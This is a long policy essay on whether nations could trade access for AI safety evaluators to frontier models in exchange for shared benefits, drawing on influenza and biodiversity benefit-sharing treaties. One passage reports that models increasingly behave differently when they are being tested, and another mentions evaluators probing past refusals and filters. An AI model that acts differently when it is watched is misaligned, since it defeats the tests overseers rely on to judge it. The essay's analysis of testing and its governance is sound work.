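# Trading evaluator access to frontier AI models for shared benefits between nations

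## What evaluator access is and how an access-for-benefits bargain works

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The few companies that build these models, known as frontier developers, are mostly in the United States, but their models can cause harm in other countries. A criminal in one country can use a model running in a second to break into computers in a third, and a pathogen designed with a model's help would spread like any other. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. They also reported that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

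The developer and its host state, the country whose law governs it, decide who may run such tests before a model comes out. The most important host states are the United States and China, and every other country depends on their consent. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests models there, has no legal power to make a company share one and relies on developers' goodwill. A host state can block access that a developer is willing to give. In July 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*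 (Stan, 2026), the administration asked both developers in September to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had reviewed them, then reversed the request the next month.

Governments outside the host states therefore have reason to look for something more reliable than goodwill. One option is a bargain to exchange access for benefits under agreed terms, as countries have tried with influenza viruses and with plants, animals and microbes.

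### What evaluators do

An evaluator is a body, independent of the developer, that tests a model for dangerous abilities or failed safeguards. Evaluator access is the permission and technical means to run these tests, before or after the model's release.

To measure a dangerous ability, an evaluator gives the model tasks that an attacker would need done, such as finding a way into a protected network, and records how often it succeeds. Ideally, the evaluator uses a version of the model that does not refuse, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. To test the safeguards, the evaluator tries to get around the refusals and filters in the version meant for the public.

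How much an evaluator can learn depends on how far into the model it can see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels:

- Black-box access lets the evaluator send queries and read the answers, sometimes along with the reasoning that the model writes out on the way.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, for example the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word.
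- White-box access opens the whole model to inspection and lets the evaluator retrain it, which can bring out abilities that ordinary queries miss.

Charnock and colleagues reasonably treat information and time as separate matters, because an evaluator with deep access but only three days to use it may find little. Most outside evaluators have black-box access and days rather than weeks to test. The British institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Charnock and colleagues worry mainly about false negatives, where a dangerous ability exists and nobody detects it, but hurried testing can also produce false alarms.

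Waiting for a model's public release is a poor substitute for evaluator access, because by then the public is already exposed to any danger. The commercial product's guardrails can also hide what the underlying model can do, and query limits may leave the evaluator with too few results for sound statistics.

A trained model's weights are the numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. If a developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and any evaluator can download it and examine its internals without permission. The dispute over access concerns models whose developers keep the weights private, and all models before release.

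### Why a government would want to repeat the tests

An AI safety institute is a government body that evaluates AI models. According to *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), the first such institutes shared a technical focus, a tie to government and a mandate centred on the safety of advanced AI. The British one, now called the AI Security Institute, is the usual model. It says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and its research includes how far AI systems can assist cyberattacks and how well safeguards prevent misuse. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries. Several of these bodies run joint tests through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

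A country can learn more from evaluator access than from the results that the developer or the American government publishes, partly because the developer knows far more than it publishes. Bengio and colleagues note that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and that outsiders often learn little of this. Some of this secrecy has good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets and security. But a reader abroad cannot tell whether a reassuring score came from a typical run or the best of many. Charnock and colleagues cite this as a reason for outside access, since a developer would find it harder to select flattering runs if an independent evaluator could repeat them. To repeat runs, the evaluator needs stable access, meaning continued use of the same version of the model after newer ones have replaced it.

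Test results can also be unreliable even when they are reported honestly. According to Bengio and colleagues, models increasingly behave differently when they are being tested, so one clean result is weak evidence, and a second evaluator with a different set-up may get a different result. Safeguards also sometimes fail when a user writes in a language that is rare in the training data. A government whose citizens speak such a language has reason to test for this, but an evaluator in Washington may never think to. The government can't build a copy of the model to test instead, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

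Permission to evaluate frontier models would not be enough for most countries. In the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a group with Chinese and British leads assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most did relatively well on institutions but worse on technical evaluation and verification. The group wants countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and open to review. A country without trained evaluators could do little with access, and it might benefit more from help training them.

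### Access and benefit-sharing

Under access and benefit-sharing (ABS), a provider grants access to a resource on agreed terms and receives a share of what the user gains from it. *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* (Hampton, Eccleston-Turner and colleagues, 2023) traces ABS to the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity. Before then, collectors and companies from richer countries often took plants and microbes from poorer ones without asking or paying, then patented what they made from them.

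Under Article 15 of the Convention on Biological Diversity, *Access to Genetic Resources*, states have sovereign rights over their natural resources, so national governments may decide who gets access to genetic resources. If a drug company wants to study a soil bacterium from another country, it must first tell that country's government what it intends to do and get its consent ("prior informed consent"), unless the government has waived this requirement. The two sides then agree on the conditions ("mutually agreed terms"). The company does its research, ideally with scientists from the providing country, and shares the results and any commercial gains with that country.

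The provider must also try to make access easier for environmentally sound uses and must not impose restrictions that defeat the Convention's purposes. The preamble, which the United Nations portal InforMEA reproduces, affirms the sovereign rights of states and also calls the conservation of biological diversity "a common concern of humankind". These two ideas are in tension, and much of the later argument about ABS is over which should take priority when a resource matters to everyone.

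Three later instruments build on this exchange. The Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 treaty whose text is in the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Nagoya Protocol on Access to Genetic Resources* (2025), sets procedures for applying the principles. A country that requires consent must explain how to apply for it, decide in writing within a reasonable time and issue a permit. Parties must also pay due regard to health emergencies. The Protocol does not apply where a specialised ABS agreement covers a particular resource.

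The Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework (PIP Framework) pairs the sharing of influenza viruses with the sharing of vaccines and other benefits. Member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted it in 2011, after Indonesia had withheld samples of bird flu. The framework uses standard material transfer agreements (SMTAs), which are fixed-form contracts that set the terms for transferring virus samples and in which vaccine makers promise benefits to WHO.

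The WHO assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. The agreement's Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing annex (PABS annex) would apply a similar exchange to pathogens with pandemic potential and to their sequence data. Sequence data is an organism's genetic code in digital form, which a laboratory can use without the physical sample. The annex is unfinished. In May 2026, governments extended the talks by a year (Buder, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, 2026), and in November they were still aiming for May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

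### How a frontier model differs from a virus

AI is similar in that one party holds something others need to examine for safety, and can refuse them access.

| | Influenza virus | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Samples of a virus that could cause a pandemic, and its sequence data | A trained model, before or after release |
| Who holds it | The country where the virus is circulating | The developer, under the law of its host state |
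| Who wants access | WHO laboratories, researchers and vaccine makers | Evaluators, including the AI safety institutes of other countries |
| What benefit follows | Vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests | From testing, warning of dangers; from using the model, income, research and better services |
| Who receives it | Mainly countries that make vaccines or can pay for them; under the PIP Framework, WHO would also distribute a share by risk and need | Mainly the developer, its host state and paying customers; warnings go to whomever the evaluator may tell |

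The last two rows matter most. Countries with virus samples needed vaccines, and the countries that made vaccines needed those samples, so they could trade, though the terms were hard to agree on. With frontier models, the developer holds both the scarce resource and most of the benefits. It has the model, earns the income from it and, as Bengio and colleagues point out, often has more capable systems in-house than any it sells. AI use is also very uneven. In early 2026, they estimated that more than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

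A government that asks to test a model and also asks for a share of the benefits is asking the same party for two things, so it must offer something in return. It might offer entry to its market, a promise to follow common safety rules, or the findings of its own evaluators. It is far from clear whether any of these is worth enough to an American developer or to the US government. The bargain is somewhat less one-sided than this suggests because foreign customers who can pay for released models already get some of the benefit without a treaty, but that also leaves less for a treaty to add.

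The source of the benefits also differs between vaccine and AI bargains. A vaccine maker uses a sample to make a product, which the two sides then divide. Testing an AI model yields knowledge about a danger, which is valuable but brings in no revenue. Any material benefit would therefore have to come from what the developer or the host state already has: cheap use of the model, computing power, or training for foreign evaluators.

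Sovereignty also applies less neatly to frontier models than to genetic resources. Genetic resources are natural resources, and a treaty recognises each state's rights over its own. A frontier model is a company's product, which the host state controls through its ordinary power over firms on its territory. Applying the Convention's principle to models would therefore do little for the countries that want access, because it would mostly confirm that the United States and China may refuse.

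### Four positions on access

There are four main positions on how other countries should get access, and some of the thinking behind them comes from the dispute over pathogens. The first is to bargain for access through one agreement that covers both testing and benefits. Its supporters can cite the suggestion in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) that a share of AI resources could bring states behind the frontier into a treaty. The second is to share without conditions. This follows Hampton and colleagues, who argue that pathogen samples and medicines should both reach those who need them and that neither should be conditional on the other. The third is to require access by law, preferably through a market-entry condition, which a seller must meet before selling a product in a country. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, would similarly enforce benefit-sharing when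 governments authorise pandemic products and manufacturers sell them. The fourth is to keep access among security partners, leaving testing to the host state and a few trusted allies. Its supporters argue that every additional evaluator is another possible route to a leak or misuse.

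## The case for bargaining: access and benefits in one agreement

Supporters of a bargain doubt that concern about safety is enough to make countries join an AI agreement or stay in it. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe a collective action problem. All countries may be better off if everyone follows common safety standards, but any one of them may do better still by ignoring the standards while the others comply. A country with a young AI industry may also stay out for fear that the rules would hold its firms back. Benefits that go only to members give countries a reason to join, because those that stay out miss the benefits.

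### Why a bargain might hold

An agreement that combines access with benefits can bring in governments that care little about the danger from AI models. A finance ministry in a poor country may have no view on whether a model can help design a pathogen, but it may well want training for the country's engineers. The US government may see no reason to let foreigners test American models, but it has sought other countries' help in restricting sales of advanced chips to China. An agreement on testing alone might attract very few signatures, but if one agreement covers all of these matters, each government can accept terms it dislikes to get terms it wants.

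Shared benefits also give governments a reason to stay in an agreement. No court can force a state to keep a promise about AI, so an agreement lasts only as long as its members prefer it to leaving. Benefits that arrive in instalments help keep them in. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes this point about advanced chips, which go out of date within years or even months. A country can't usefully stockpile them, so it would soon fall behind if its suppliers cut it off. Evaluator access could work in a similar way, since a developer could renew it with each new model for as long as the other side kept its promises.

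The usual precedent is nuclear energy. In the 1950s the United States offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology through Atoms for Peace. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, promotes that technology and also inspects nuclear sites. Belfield counts 178 of the 193 United Nations members as members of the agency. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later strengthened the exchange by allowing exports of nuclear material only to countries that comply with the agency's safeguards. This is good evidence that a bargain over a dangerous technology can last for decades, but weaker evidence that the benefits made countries join, because many had security reasons to do so anyway. The technology that Atoms for Peace spread may also have helped some countries towards a bomb.

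### What the proposals would trade

Proposals to apply this reasoning to AI go back at least to Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), whose *International Institutions for Advanced AI* sketched a "Frontier AI Collaborative". Governments and development programmes would pool money, developers would supply models under contract, and the Collaborative would pass the models on to countries that private firms serve badly, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi buys vaccines for poorer countries. More speculatively, Ho and colleagues suggested that a country might have to adopt stricter AI regulation, or accept limits on military AI, to join. They weren't confident that this would work, because many countries lack the schools, infrastructure and local firms to make much use of a model, and handing out general-purpose models could spread the abilities the rules are meant to contain.

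Belfield would use chips instead of models. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the supply of the most advanced chips. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", they would sell these chips in large numbers only to countries that follow the safeguards of a new international AI agency. The buyers would regulate their own developers and let the agency monitor them.

Belfield's paper mentions the Nagoya Protocol only in a footnote about what countries outside the main arrangement might receive. Belfield observes that many international agreements, including the protocol, look like "deals", and suggests two things that the countries of the Global South might bring to a deal on AI. One is the "data commons" on which developers train their models, which may resemble genetic resources. The other is prevention of misuse, since a criminal with an AI model in a poor country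 could endanger rich countries, as a biosafety failure there could. Belfield leaves open how much bargaining power these contributions provide. The comparison between training data and genetic resources seems the weaker of the two, because developers have already copied much of that data from the public web, whereas a country with a virus outbreak can still refuse to send the next sample.

The essay *Sharing the AI Windfall* comes closest to a trade in model access. The US government would give allied states monitored access to private frontier models, and the allies would take steps at home to stop AI weapons from spreading. Rivals might get narrower models, useful mainly for defence, in exchange for promising to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal model weights.

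The essay distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which shifts it. Most of its options are benefit-sharing. The United States could share a model that is one to three generations old, slow it down, filter its answers, or cut off access at any time. This might satisfy an ordinary user, but it would be nearly useless to an evaluator who wants to test the newest model before release.

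Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) put more weight on fairness in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*. They want to spread AI's gains safely to "Global Majority" countries, broadly those of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Their framework has three pillars. The first two are redistribution of economic gains and technology transfer with training, through which the countries and companies that lead in AI would give money, technology and skills to those that don't. The third is non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities, which limits what the leaders may pass on.

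A companion piece, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), applies the idea to the summit India hosted in February 2026. It proposes that India use its public supercomputers to offer partner countries computing credits, multilingual models and training. It also suggests patent pools, in which owners license their patents together on easier terms, as some drug makers have done for life-saving medicines. Under this plan, a Global Majority country would provide much of the benefit, and the other countries would not have to wait for the United States or China.

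### What the benefits cost

Dennis and colleagues survey the options for sharing AI's benefits without arguing for a single plan. They find three motives for sharing. The first is to promote economic growth in poorer countries, and the second is to enable those countries to build and regulate AI themselves. The third is geopolitical, as a leading state may share benefits to win partners, enlarge its companies' markets or get others to adopt safety standards. China's Global AI Governance Initiative lists "shared benefits" among its principles, and in 2024 the United States joined a $100 million pledge for AI in developing countries.

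These motives can conflict. A leading state might require recipients to use its companies' cloud services, or forbid them to develop competing models. Those terms could win it a partner, but they would make the recipient more dependent on foreign technology. A recipient that has planned around the benefits would also suffer if the provider withdrew them. This is a problem for supporters of a bargain, because the provider's power to stop future benefits is supposed to hold the agreement together.

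Each form of sharing also has its own costs, according to Dennis and colleagues:

| Form of sharing | What might change hands | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Development resources | Computing power, technical training, data, knowledge of training methods | Recipients could build dangerous systems; one resource is of little use without the others; leading developers may progress more slowly |
| Access to AI systems | Cheaper or subsidised use, open-weight models | More people could misuse the models; subsidies are expensive; many countries lack reliable electricity and internet |
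| Financial proceeds | A share of profits, tax revenue or dividends | Directors have duties to shareholders; someone must decide who gets the money and through which institutions |

In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription came to at least a fifth of average yearly income in low-income countries. About a third of the world's people had no reliable internet connection, so a lower price would not have helped them much. Only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the United Nations target for foreign aid in 2023, so poorer countries have reason to doubt a promise to share AI profits.

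Benefit-sharing may also be unnecessary if the market spreads AI's benefits without it. Dennis and colleagues note that prices were falling quickly and that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Unconditional aid could also make an agreement unnecessary. Dennis and colleagues see little risk in digital infrastructure and in AI applications for health, education and farming, and think donors could start providing them at once. If donors did so, they could no longer offer those things in exchange for evaluator access.

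Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, doubt that benefit-sharing will do much for the weaker side. They argue that earlier schemes in global health and outer space rarely changed the balance of power, and that AI benefits are becoming another tool in the rivalry between the United States and China. Wiaterek later worked on the Oxford framework, so the criticism comes from someone who wants benefit-sharing to succeed. Their argument suggests that a country should work out what it can demand before considering what others might offer.

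### Paying for cooperation and paying for access

In most of these proposals, the countries that are ahead in AI provide benefits, and other countries agree to follow safety rules in return. With evaluator access, the developer and its host state must be persuaded, so they need to receive something in exchange. Cheap computing power for Kenya may give Kenya a reason to sign an agreement, but it gives an American developer no reason to let Kenyan or British evaluators test its next model.

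The case for benefit-sharing therefore needs further argument before it applies to evaluator access. It explains why countries without frontier developers would join an agreement, but it gives the United States little reason to join beyond the hope that others will behave more safely in return.

Another of Belfield's proposals does offer countries access in exchange for contributions. The United States and its allies would build frontier models in a joint project with private companies. The allies would contribute money, researchers, energy and their part of the chip supply chain. In return, they could use the resulting model through a controlled connection or receive a copy of the weights for a licensed body at home. Belfield compares this with the Joint Strike Fighter, a military aircraft that several allies helped to fund while the United States kept first access to its most advanced capabilities.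 The allies would mainly gain the use of a model rather than the right to test it, although Belfield also wants the project to carry out evaluations throughout training. The plan also depends on governments taking a leading role in work that private companies now do.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* points to a more modest trade, in which the United States offers a role in evaluation as a benefit in return for cooperation. Its list of possible benefits includes "seats at the table", such as letting other states add their own tests to those that American models undergo and giving them regular updates on American AI development.

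This may be the most promising form of the bargain. The proposals assume that the US government wants things from other countries, such as controls on chip exports, rules against proliferation and diplomatic support. A country that can supply them could ask for evaluator access in return, without inventing a new benefit or raising money. Dennis and colleagues point out that American controls on chip sales to China already rely on Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Most countries have nothing comparable to offer, so such a trade would probably begin with a small group.

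It would also give the developer nothing in return. The US government would get the cooperation, while the company would have to spend staff time on the tests and risk exposing its trade secrets. A host state can also overrule a willing developer, as the White House tried to do over the British tests. An agreement that satisfies only one of the two can fail because of the other, so a package would need to offer something to both.

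### What evaluating countries could offer

A developer that sells its models around the world would presumably prefer one thorough test to a dozen overlapping ones. Belfield expects companies to dislike supplying the same information repeatedly, or waiting through several rounds of tests that produce the same evidence. OpenAI expresses a similar wish in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. It helped found the Appia Foundation, which will write common criteria for assessing AI systems so that others can reuse the evidence, and it wants national testing bodies to recognise evidence that they trust.

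A group of countries could therefore offer to accept a single test if the developer allows deep access and enough time. This benefits the developer only if those countries would otherwise have insisted on their own tests. A country that relies on someone else's test also gives up part of the independent check it wanted, though it would lose less with a joint team that included members from each country.

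Good testing also benefits the company whose models are tested. OpenAI reports that its work with the American and British institutes, which covered dangerous capabilities and safeguards against biological misuse, "led to concrete improvements in our systems". Few other countries can match those two institutes in every area. Belfield suggests institutes might specialise, with one concentrating on how models work internally and another on biology. A small institute that became the best in the world at one kind of test would have a better claim to access than one that did a little of everything.

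Many countries already have expertise in languages where safeguards are sometimes weak. A government could provide native speakers as testers, and data in languages for which the developer has little. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative mentions a Nigerian model, N-ATLAS, as an example of multilingual work outside the leading countries. A developer that fixes a weak safeguard in Hausa or Yoruba also improves a product it may hope to sell in Nigeria.

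A government could also offer incident data. A developer can see what people type into its model, but it often can't see what happened to the victims afterwards. Police forces, banks and hospitals may know. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that harms such as disinformation and biometric surveillance fall especially on developing countries, where few people document them. It proposes that Global Majority countries lead a review of what AI systems do after release. A government with good records could share them with developers in confidence and ask for evaluator access in return. Such records are perhaps the nearest thing to a virus sample, since they originate in the country and the developer can't easily get them elsewhere. They also raise the same objection, that a government holding back a warning to get better terms may put other people in danger.

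Some countries could offer a place to run the models. Belfield estimates that the largest training run of 2030 might need five gigawatts of electricity, about the output of the largest nuclear power plants, and names Canada, France and Scandinavia as places with cheap and plentiful energy. A country that hosted a data centre could ask for its own evaluators to work there, though Belfield expects the United States to want the most important computing clusters on its own soil. A country could also build a smaller, secure site where the developer runs a copy of a model for testing and removes it afterwards. The developer would need to be very confident in the site's security. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company yet protected its weights well enough to be likely to stop a criminal syndicate or a disloyal employee.

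Developers would notice an offer of market entry soonest. A government could give faster approval or public contracts to developers that admit its evaluators, and keep out those that don't. Ho and colleagues suggest that countries might restrict AI imports in the same way that they close their airspace to flights from places that lack international safety certification. Wiaterek and Snoeij think India, which was already OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025, could use its market to seek access to advanced models and the means to build them. A government could equally ask for testing. An offer like this is close to a legal requirement, and the main difference is whether a developer can turn it down and still do business in the country.

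Most of these offers are aimed at developers. The more valuable ones for the host state are probably help with export controls, warnings about attacks that use its companies' models, and political support. How much any of these would matter to Washington or Beijing depends on what each government could get without an agreement.

### The missing contract

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a draft agreement on access to AI models that follows the pattern of the influenza contracts. The proposals describe institutions, principles and kinds of benefit, but none sets out a standard contract under which a developer gives evaluators a model on fixed terms and receives something specific in exchange.

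Existing arrangements cover parts of this. In a 2024 memorandum, the British and American institutes planned to share information, exchange staff and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model. The memorandum was between the two governments, and no developer was a party to it. OpenAI's testing partnerships give the institutes access and help the company improve its safeguards, but the British partnership depends on OpenAI's continued consent.

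A drafter would also have to define "access." The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, and Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't specify what that means in practice. Under a clause this vague, a country could give up something valuable and receive a few days of ordinary queries in return.

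## The case for sharing without conditions

Some critics object to the exchange itself, however well the contract is drafted. They think other countries need both safety information and a share of the benefits, and that each is worth providing for its own sake. If one is made conditional on the other, a country can end up with neither when talks break down.

The fullest version of this argument comes from the dispute over sharing pathogens. Hampton and colleagues, who want samples and medicines to be shared separately, think governments adopted access and benefit-sharing in public health largely because it already existed.

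### How fairness came to mean a trade

ABS began as a way to protect wildlife. The governments that negotiated the Convention on Biological Diversity hoped that making companies pay for genetic resources would give the countries that held them a financial reason to conserve them. Hampton and colleagues argue that three decades of ABS contracts have not produced fair outcomes. Many are also confidential, so outsiders can't check whether a particular one was fair.

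The idea then moved into public health with the PIP Framework, which became the model for the pandemic treaty that governments began negotiating after COVID-19. They had good reason to make equity its central aim, since by March 2021 wealthy countries had ordered about 70% of that year's expected COVID-19 vaccine supply for about 16% of the world's people. But negotiators needed a way to turn equity into rules, and ABS was familiar. Hampton and colleagues call this path dependency, meaning an early choice makes it progressively harder to return to the alternatives.

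Hampton and colleagues point out that COVID-19 exposed two separate problems. Scientists needed samples of the virus, and poorer countries needed vaccines. China did not readily share physical samples in the early days. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant, and other countries responded with trade and travel restrictions. A contract promising vaccines for samples would not have prevented those restrictions. Hampton and colleagues think anyone designing a system from scratch would deal with samples and medicines separately.

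Talks on AI could go the same way. A government may start by saying that poorer countries deserve a fair share of AI's benefits, and end up discussing what those countries should give in return.

### Who loses when benefits must be earned

A trade leaves out countries that have nothing to offer. If WHO gave vaccines only to countries that supplied virus samples, those with good laboratories would do best, because identifying and sequencing a virus takes a laboratory, and the poorest countries would probably get least. WHO can avoid this by distributing vaccines according to need. But then a country qualifies for the same vaccines whether or not it has sent any samples, so the promise of vaccines gives it little reason to send them. Wealthy countries that make their own vaccines have even less reason.

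This objection seems at least as strong for AI. The Netherlands can offer help with controls on chip-making equipment, and India can offer a large market. Malawi can offer neither, but a criminal with a capable model can attack a Malawian hospital as easily as a Dutch one. If countries had to offer something in return for a role in testing, Malawi might be among the last to hear about a danger the evaluators had found.

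Trading also changes the behavior of countries that do have something to offer. A government and a vaccine maker both want to stop a pandemic, but a contract makes them seller and buyer, and each tries to get more out of the other. Hampton and colleagues worry most that countries will withhold samples in the hope of a better private deal. They report that such bargaining has already harmed science, because some vaccine developers used a less suitable strain when researchers couldn't negotiate access to the best one.

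With AI, a government might hold back evidence of fraud in the same way, and a developer might offer deep testing only to governments that promised light regulation. Nobody has yet made such a bargain, but the incentives would be much the same.

### Two systems instead of one

Hampton and colleagues want laboratories to share pathogens and data as openly as feasible, and they want every country to have fair access to medicines whether or not it contributes samples. They also want poorer regions to receive technology, know-how and help building their own capacity before the next pandemic.

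If the system for distributing medicines were set up first, poorer countries would no longer need to keep their samples as a bargaining chip. One possibility is a permanent version of COVAX, the scheme that pooled purchases of COVID-19 vaccines, funded by levies on drug companies and with orders placed well in advance. This would be a lot to ask of wealthy governments. COVAX fell far short of its targets, partly because those same governments bought vaccines for themselves first. Anyone who appeals to solidarity has to explain why these governments would behave better next time, and this is probably the weakest part of the proposal.

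Strobeyko (2026), in *When science meets sovereignty*, reaches a related view from genetic sequence data. He reviewed access and benefit-sharing (ABS) laws in 14 countries and found that many had extended state control from physical samples to the data. Using such data without a permit in Namibia can lead to up to ten years in prison. Strobeyko argues that sovereignty, meaning control within a border, is poorly suited to information that crosses borders so easily. One group of linked public databases holds about 228 million annotated sequences and has at least ten million users a year. If one country makes access difficult, a company can look for comparable material in another with weaker rules.

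His alternative is joint stewardship. States would keep sovereignty over their genetic resources, but they would pool the data and govern it together, with scientists and database managers helping to set the rules. Access would be easy, and obligations would arise later, when a user published a paper, applied for a patent or sold a product. Brazil already does something like this. A company can use sequence data from Brazilian genetic resources without a permit but must register the work. If it sells a product based on those resources, it normally pays 1% of its net revenue from that product into a national fund.

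Strobeyko's proposal therefore still has conditions, but it moves them from access to use. He warns that open access without a credible way of sharing benefits can reproduce the unfairness that led countries to claim sovereignty over viruses. *A roadmap to equity in pandemic preparedness, prevention and response* (Walckiers, Frison and Aubry, 2024) makes a similar objection to the claim that open data is itself a benefit. A country that can't develop or manufacture a drug gains much less from a public database than one that can.

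Joint stewardship would suit AI test results better than AI models. Like sequence data, results can't reliably be taken back once shared, because anyone can copy them. A developer can keep a model on its own computers and decide who may query it, so controlling access works much better for models than for data. The objection about unequal benefits applies to both, so a serious policy of open sharing would have to include training for evaluators.

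### AI safety as a global public good

A public good is something that nobody can be excluded from using and that people can use without leaving less for others. A stable climate is the usual example. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) ask whether AI safety fits this description.

Safety knowledge is partly a public good. If one laboratory finds a better way to detect a dangerous ability, others can use the method without making it less useful to anyone else. People everywhere also benefit when a developer fixes a model that could have helped someone make a weapon. But a developer can keep the method itself secret, so it becomes available to everyone only if someone decides to release it.

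There may be too little safety work because a company pays the full cost of making its model safer but receives only part of the benefit, while other companies and countries enjoy the rest for free. This is a good argument for governments to fund safety research and publish it, but a weaker one for expecting companies to publish their own. Blomquist and colleagues warn that companies might invest less in safety if they had to bear the cost and then share what they learned. They also worry that calling safety a global responsibility could make the few developers and states that create most of the risk feel less responsible for it.

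A leading country sometimes gives away safety technology to protect itself. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes how the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets, and the United States had no need to ask for anything in return because both countries gained from a lower risk of accidental escalation.

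Casper, Mindermann and colleagues (2026) compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but cooperate on safety information and standards. They think that sharing much of what they learn from safety research, except sensitive intellectual property, would put participants at little or no competitive disadvantage. Their report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading American and Chinese developers.

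### What to publish and what to hold back

If safety information is a public good, developers and evaluators should publish their test results and methods instead of sharing them only with partners. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, gives two practical reasons. Clear reports help outsiders prepare for a dangerous ability before it arrives, for example by adding safeguards or speeding up work on defences. They also help other researchers improve the tests, which is valuable because the field is young.

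The tools could be public too. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes that countries jointly build testing platforms, sets of test questions and risk-assessment tools for national regulators to share. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has already run a pilot test with two existing software tools, Inspect from the British institute and Moonshot from Singapore. Casper and colleagues would add risk thresholds, the agreed points at which a test result requires action. A small country could use all of this without having to offer anything in exchange.

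Safety work is hard to separate from capability work. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which can help people oversee a model but also build a more powerful one. Bucknall and colleagues describe the same problem in testing. Evaluators use special techniques to draw out a model's best performance, since otherwise they might miss a dangerous ability. One early technique, telling the model to "think step by step", improved results on many tasks, and developers later built it into some of their products. A rival who learns of a new technique of this kind could use it to improve a model. A precise test for a dangerous ability could also serve as a target for someone who wants to build a model that has it.

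Blomquist and colleagues list monitoring tools, testing protocols and incident response plans as work that can be shared without advancing capabilities much. They consider alignment research, which tries to make models act as their developers intend, and reliability improvements much harder to separate from capabilities. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals could cooperate more easily on shared protocols, and on ways to verify claims about AI systems, than on evaluations. This complicates the case for publishing evaluations to everyone, because the readers would include rivals.

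A developer or evaluator can deal with some of this by choosing how much to disclose. Charnock and colleagues describe a range of options for what a developer tells outside evaluators about its own tests, from yes-or-no statements through descriptions of the methods to full transcripts. Transcripts are the best check on a claim, but they may contain hazardous information, so the developer might redact them or restrict who sees them. The same range could apply to publication, with results and general methods open to everyone and dangerous details shared only with people who can protect them. Access to those details would still be conditional, but the condition would be based on security, and a poor country could meet it even if it had nothing to trade.

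### What influenza suggests about companies

Supporters of a bargain can fairly reply that the world has already tried unconditional sharing. Until 2006, countries sent influenza samples to WHO's laboratories without asking for anything specific in return. Companies used samples to make vaccines that many of the supplying countries couldn't afford, and those countries lost trust in the arrangement, most visibly when Indonesia stopped sending its samples.

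Hampton and colleagues could answer that influenza tested only half of their proposal, since the samples were free but the vaccines were not. But that half may be the one that usually gets carried out. A laboratory can send a sample this week at little cost, whereas a promise of affordable vaccines is expensive and has to be kept years later, during an emergency. By then, a country that has already shared its samples has little leverage to enforce the promise. The objection from influenza is therefore strong against any plan that starts with free access and leaves the benefits for later.

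This argument applies less well to AI companies. Indonesia supplied virus samples and then struggled to get the resulting vaccine. A developer that publishes its test results has no similar grievance, because it keeps the model and the income from it. The developer is more likely to never start sharing than to start and later lose trust. A government that withholds a virus has to answer to other governments, and it may need their help in the next outbreak. A company has no general duty to share what it knows unless a law or contract creates one, and its findings may embarrass it or help a competitor.

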